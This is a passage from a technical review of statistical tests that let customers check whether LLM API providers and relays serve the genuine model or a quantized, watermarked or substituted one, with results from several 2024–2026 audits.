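where Pᵢ(v) and Qᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the two models put token v in position i, and the sum covers every position and token. In effect, the test compares how often each token appears in each place.

This comparison can work with few responses. Ten responses from each model to each of 25 prompts give 1,125 pairs within each model and 2,500 between the models, and any pair may share some tokens. By contrast, a kernel that counts only identical responses finds few or no matches in long texts. But the Hamming kernel ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers "yes, yes" or "no, no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, no" or "no, yes" with equal probability. Each word is equally common in each position for both models, so the MMD is zero, although a discriminator could learn to tell many of these answers apart.

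In simulations with an average of ten responses to each of 25 Wikipedia prompts, the test's median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4% at the 5% level. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a provider recognise its text later.) Power varied widely between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
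| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The Hamming test was much worse at detecting fp16, a format that stores a model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. With enough responses, other tests could detect this change every time, but the Hamming test improved only slowly. This weakness matters little for most audits, because providers commonly serve models in 16 bits and few customers would object.

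### Thirty-one endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each model as genuine, so a test rejected an endpoint only if the endpoint differed from both at the 1% level. A genuine endpoint matches at least one of the two, so this rule keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. They repeated each test on different samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it.

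The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks AI. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The responses from Perplexity's version also seemed less varied than those from Meta's, which could mean a different model or just a lower temperature.

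The other 20 endpoints may not all have been genuine. APIs return text instead of tokens, so the audit had to compare characters, which lowers power. When Gao and colleagues applied the full procedure to their own quantized copies, it always detected the 4-bit versions, but it never detected the 8-bit Llama 3 8B and detected the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses. More data would help, since in a simpler test on Llama 3 8B, going from ten to 50 responses per prompt raised power against 8-bit quantization from 0.30 to 0.96.

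### What a discriminator could do with the same budget

Suppose an auditor has 250 responses from each model. The discriminator trains on 125 from each, and the test uses the remaining 250. By the power formula given earlier, the discriminator needs a true accuracy of about 57.8% for the test to have 80% power at the 5% level. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the discriminator classifies at least 139 of the 250 held-out responses correctly.

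A discriminator could probably reach 57.8% accuracy if the provider had swapped in another company's model, since Sun and colleagues got well above chance with ten training samples. A smaller model from the same family would be harder to detect, since accuracy on one pair of Qwen models was only 63.1% even with 10,000 training responses from each. For 8-bit quantization, the encoders that Cai and colleagues trained stayed near 50% even with that much data, so 125 responses would almost certainly be too few.

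With this budget, the Hamming test detected every swap between different model families in Gao and colleagues' simulations, even when comparing characters. It also tests for changes prompt by prompt, whereas a discriminator given ten responses per prompt can train on only about five from each model. The Hamming test's fixed kernel is therefore the better choice for detecting quantization at this sample size. Both methods would probably detect swaps between companies, but nobody appears to have measured a discriminator's power with 125 training responses per model.

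Auditors of open-weight models can run the genuine model themselves to measure almost exactly how often the discriminator mistakes a genuine response for one from the endpoint. Only the 125 held-out endpoint responses then add much random error, so the required accuracy falls from 57.8% to about 55.6%. The auditors still have only 125 endpoint responses for training.

### Choosing prompts instead of training

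Carefully chosen prompts can make a very simple statistic powerful. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. It uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. With so few possible answers, 50 responses are enough to estimate how often a model gives each one.

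The audit has three steps:

1. Collect 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted endpoint and store the counts.
2. Collect 50 answers to each prompt from the relay, or 250 in total.
3. Compare the counts for each prompt with a chi-squared test, then combine the five p-values.

The last step uses the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value to tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. This gives the smallest p-values most of the weight. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so the four uninformative prompts don't hide the difference.

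Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways for one of 16 models to replace another, with 1,000 audits for each. The hardest case was Tencent's Hy3 replacing GLM-5.3, where the average p-value was still about 0.005. In a closer look at four of the claimed models, audits with 50 answers per prompt were correct more than 99.5% of the time for each, counting both genuine and replaced models. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the stored answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

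*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) searches for even more sensitive prompts, where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, the model should always give the same first token, but in practice rounding and small hardware variations make it alternate between the two. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then gives mostly one of them. The auditor collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, then checks for a change by comparing the answer frequencies with those in only three new answers per prompt.

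In tests on nine small models with slight changes such as brief fine-tuning, this method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.90. Checking an endpoint every hour with it would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached an AUC of 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Like Parikh's one-word questions, both methods could miss a change that affects only long essays or code.

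### Reusing a discriminator

An auditor who suspects a particular substitute can train a discriminator in advance if both that model and the genuine one are available elsewhere. The auditor can collect thousands of responses from each, train once, and reuse the discriminator in many small audits. All 250 endpoint responses can then be used for testing. If the auditor also measures the discriminator's error rate on new responses from the genuine model, an accuracy of only about 53.9% is enough for 80% power.

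If the discriminator for the pair of Qwen models with 63.1% accuracy makes errors equally often on both, it labels 36.9% of the genuine model's responses and 63.1% of the substitute's responses as coming from the substitute. An audit then needs about 23 endpoint responses for 80% power, so training a discriminator can be practical if it is reused in a hundred audits, even if it would be impractical for one.

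A wrong guess about the substitute doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but it can reduce the test's power, because a discriminator trained to recognise one small model may fail to detect another. For an unknown substitute, the auditor may have to train on responses from the endpoint itself, or can train a separate discriminator for each likely substitute. With 15 candidates and a threshold of 0.05/15 for each, the test needs only about twice as many endpoint responses as with one candidate.

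Miao and colleagues also use stored answers to identify a substitute from 15 candidates, by adding log-probabilities much as Parikh did. In simulations, the method picked the right model 63% of the time with one answer per prompt, 98% with five and 99.9% with ten. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the simulated answers were drawn from the same stored frequencies that the method used to classify them.

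Reuse can't help if the discriminator learns nothing, as happened with Cai and colleagues' encoders. Training the discriminator on a fixed set of 25 prompts and sending those same prompts in every audit might work better for detecting quantization.

### When only some responses come from a substitute

A provider can save money and lower the risk of detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Let s be the share it sends there. Suppose a discriminator attributes a share a of the genuine model's responses to the substitute, and a share b of the substitute's own responses. For the mixed traffic, this share is (1 − s)a + sb, which exceeds a by

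s(b − a).

When the provider replaces every response, the difference is b − a, and the accuracy margin ε is half of that. Replacing only a fraction s of the responses shrinks the margin to sε. For small margins, the test needs about 1.55/ε² held-out responses, so partial replacement increases the number needed by a factor of about 1/s². The table shows this for a discriminator that is right 70% of the time under full replacement.

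| Share replaced | Accuracy | Held-out responses for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 37 |
| 50% | 60% | 153 |
| 20% | 54% | 964 |
| 10% | 52% | 3,860 |

With 250 held-out responses, this discriminator has 80% power only if the provider replaces at least 39% of responses. Detection is even harder if the auditor has to train on the mixed traffic. If the provider replaces 20% of responses, only about 25 of the 125 training responses from the endpoint come from the substitute, and the other 100 carry the same label although they are genuine.

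A very accurate reusable discriminator can need far fewer responses than the 1/s² rule predicts. Suppose it correctly identifies 97% of responses from each model, and the provider serves 5% of responses from a substitute model. The discriminator then attributes 7.7% of the endpoint's responses to the substitute, compared with 3% for a genuine endpoint. An auditor who knows the 3% rate can detect this difference with about 130 endpoint responses. Counting the discriminator's correct answers on equal numbers of responses from each model would take about 2,800 responses in total.

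The MMD has the same problem, because the squared distance is multiplied by s². Cai and colleagues mixed 8-bit and full-precision responses from two 70B Llama models. Gao and colleagues' test nearly always detects the 8-bit versions when every response comes from them. When only 20% of the responses were 8-bit, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. At that share, the squared MMD is 4% of its full value, so restoring the original power would take roughly 25 times as much data, or about 6,250 responses from each source instead of 250.

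Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more from a small number of queries by using the genuine model's probabilities. They send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. They score every response by how far down its tokens tend to rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, they then rank the endpoint's score among the 100 local scores. The test checks whether these ranks are spread evenly from lowest to highest, as they would be if the models were the same.

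Power was measured with 100 endpoint responses at every share from 0% to 100%, then averaged. Against 4-bit versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the rank test averaged 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, and the Hamming test averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 against them. For comparison, a test that always detected shares above 10% and never detected smaller ones would average 0.90.

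*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a relay with obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and counts how often the relay's answers differ. In simulations where only some requests went to a substitute, two rounds of questions detected the substitution 95% of the time once the substitute's share of traffic reached 15% to 34% for cheap models, or 22% to 55% for models of a similar class to the genuine one. Very small shares therefore remain hard to detect, even with questions chosen for the purpose.

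### The same model under different settings

A customer usually wants to know whether the provider is using the right model, but a two-sample test can also reject because the provider changed the settings.

Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models in up to 26 ways and ran 100 audits for each combination. Even some minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, often made the audit reject three of the models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was rejected less often, at most 31% of the time after a minor change. Asking for a certain answer style or format made the audit reject DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time.

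A classifier trained in advance can also raise false alarms when a model's prompt or settings change. Fang and colleagues ran several audits on five models, each under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. Gao and colleagues' test falsely flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 cases, and LLMmap, a reusable trained classifier, did so in 19 of 30. LLMmap also missed 14 of 60 real substitutions. Fang and colleagues' factual questions raised no false alarms and caught all 60 substitutions, probably because a model's knowledge changes little when its tone changes.

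A model's choice of tools is another fairly stable signal. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three different email services, and record which one it picks. They compare the choices with an MMD and shuffle labels within each task. When they added system prompts to genuine models, this test raised false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test and 53% for the rank test.

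Both teams were testing their own methods, but their results suggest that what an auditor measures matters more here than whether the statistic is fixed or learned. An auditor could also train a discriminator on genuine responses collected under many settings, and flag the endpoint only if its scores fall outside the range those settings produce.

### What field audits cannot show

In a simulation, researchers know which model wrote each response, so they can count false alarms and missed substitutions. An auditor of a live service rarely knows this. Gao and colleagues could therefore tell that responses from the 11 endpoints they flagged differed from those of Meta's models, but not why they differed or how many altered endpoints passed the audit.

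Trivial details can make a test reject. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, the Hamming test rejected every time, but the rank test rejected only 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the Hamming test rejected 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem, because the standard template for Llama 3.1 adds the current date to each prompt. Providers' reported token counts showed that they were not using this template, so the researchers left the date out too.

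Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. At the 5% level, 28 genuine endpoints would produce one or two false alarms on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. Six of the seven offered Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one. This pattern is consistent with platforms substituting other models to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

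A relay might also detect an audit and send those requests to the genuine model, in which case the results would not show which model handles its normal traffic. Repeated requests to pick a letter are easy to spot, but ordinary prompts sent once each are much harder to distinguish from normal use.

A provider's own records sometimes confirm a change found in an audit. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of these, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The changelog also mentioned replacing a DeepSeek model that had changed on two other companies' endpoints, and those companies may have made the same switch.
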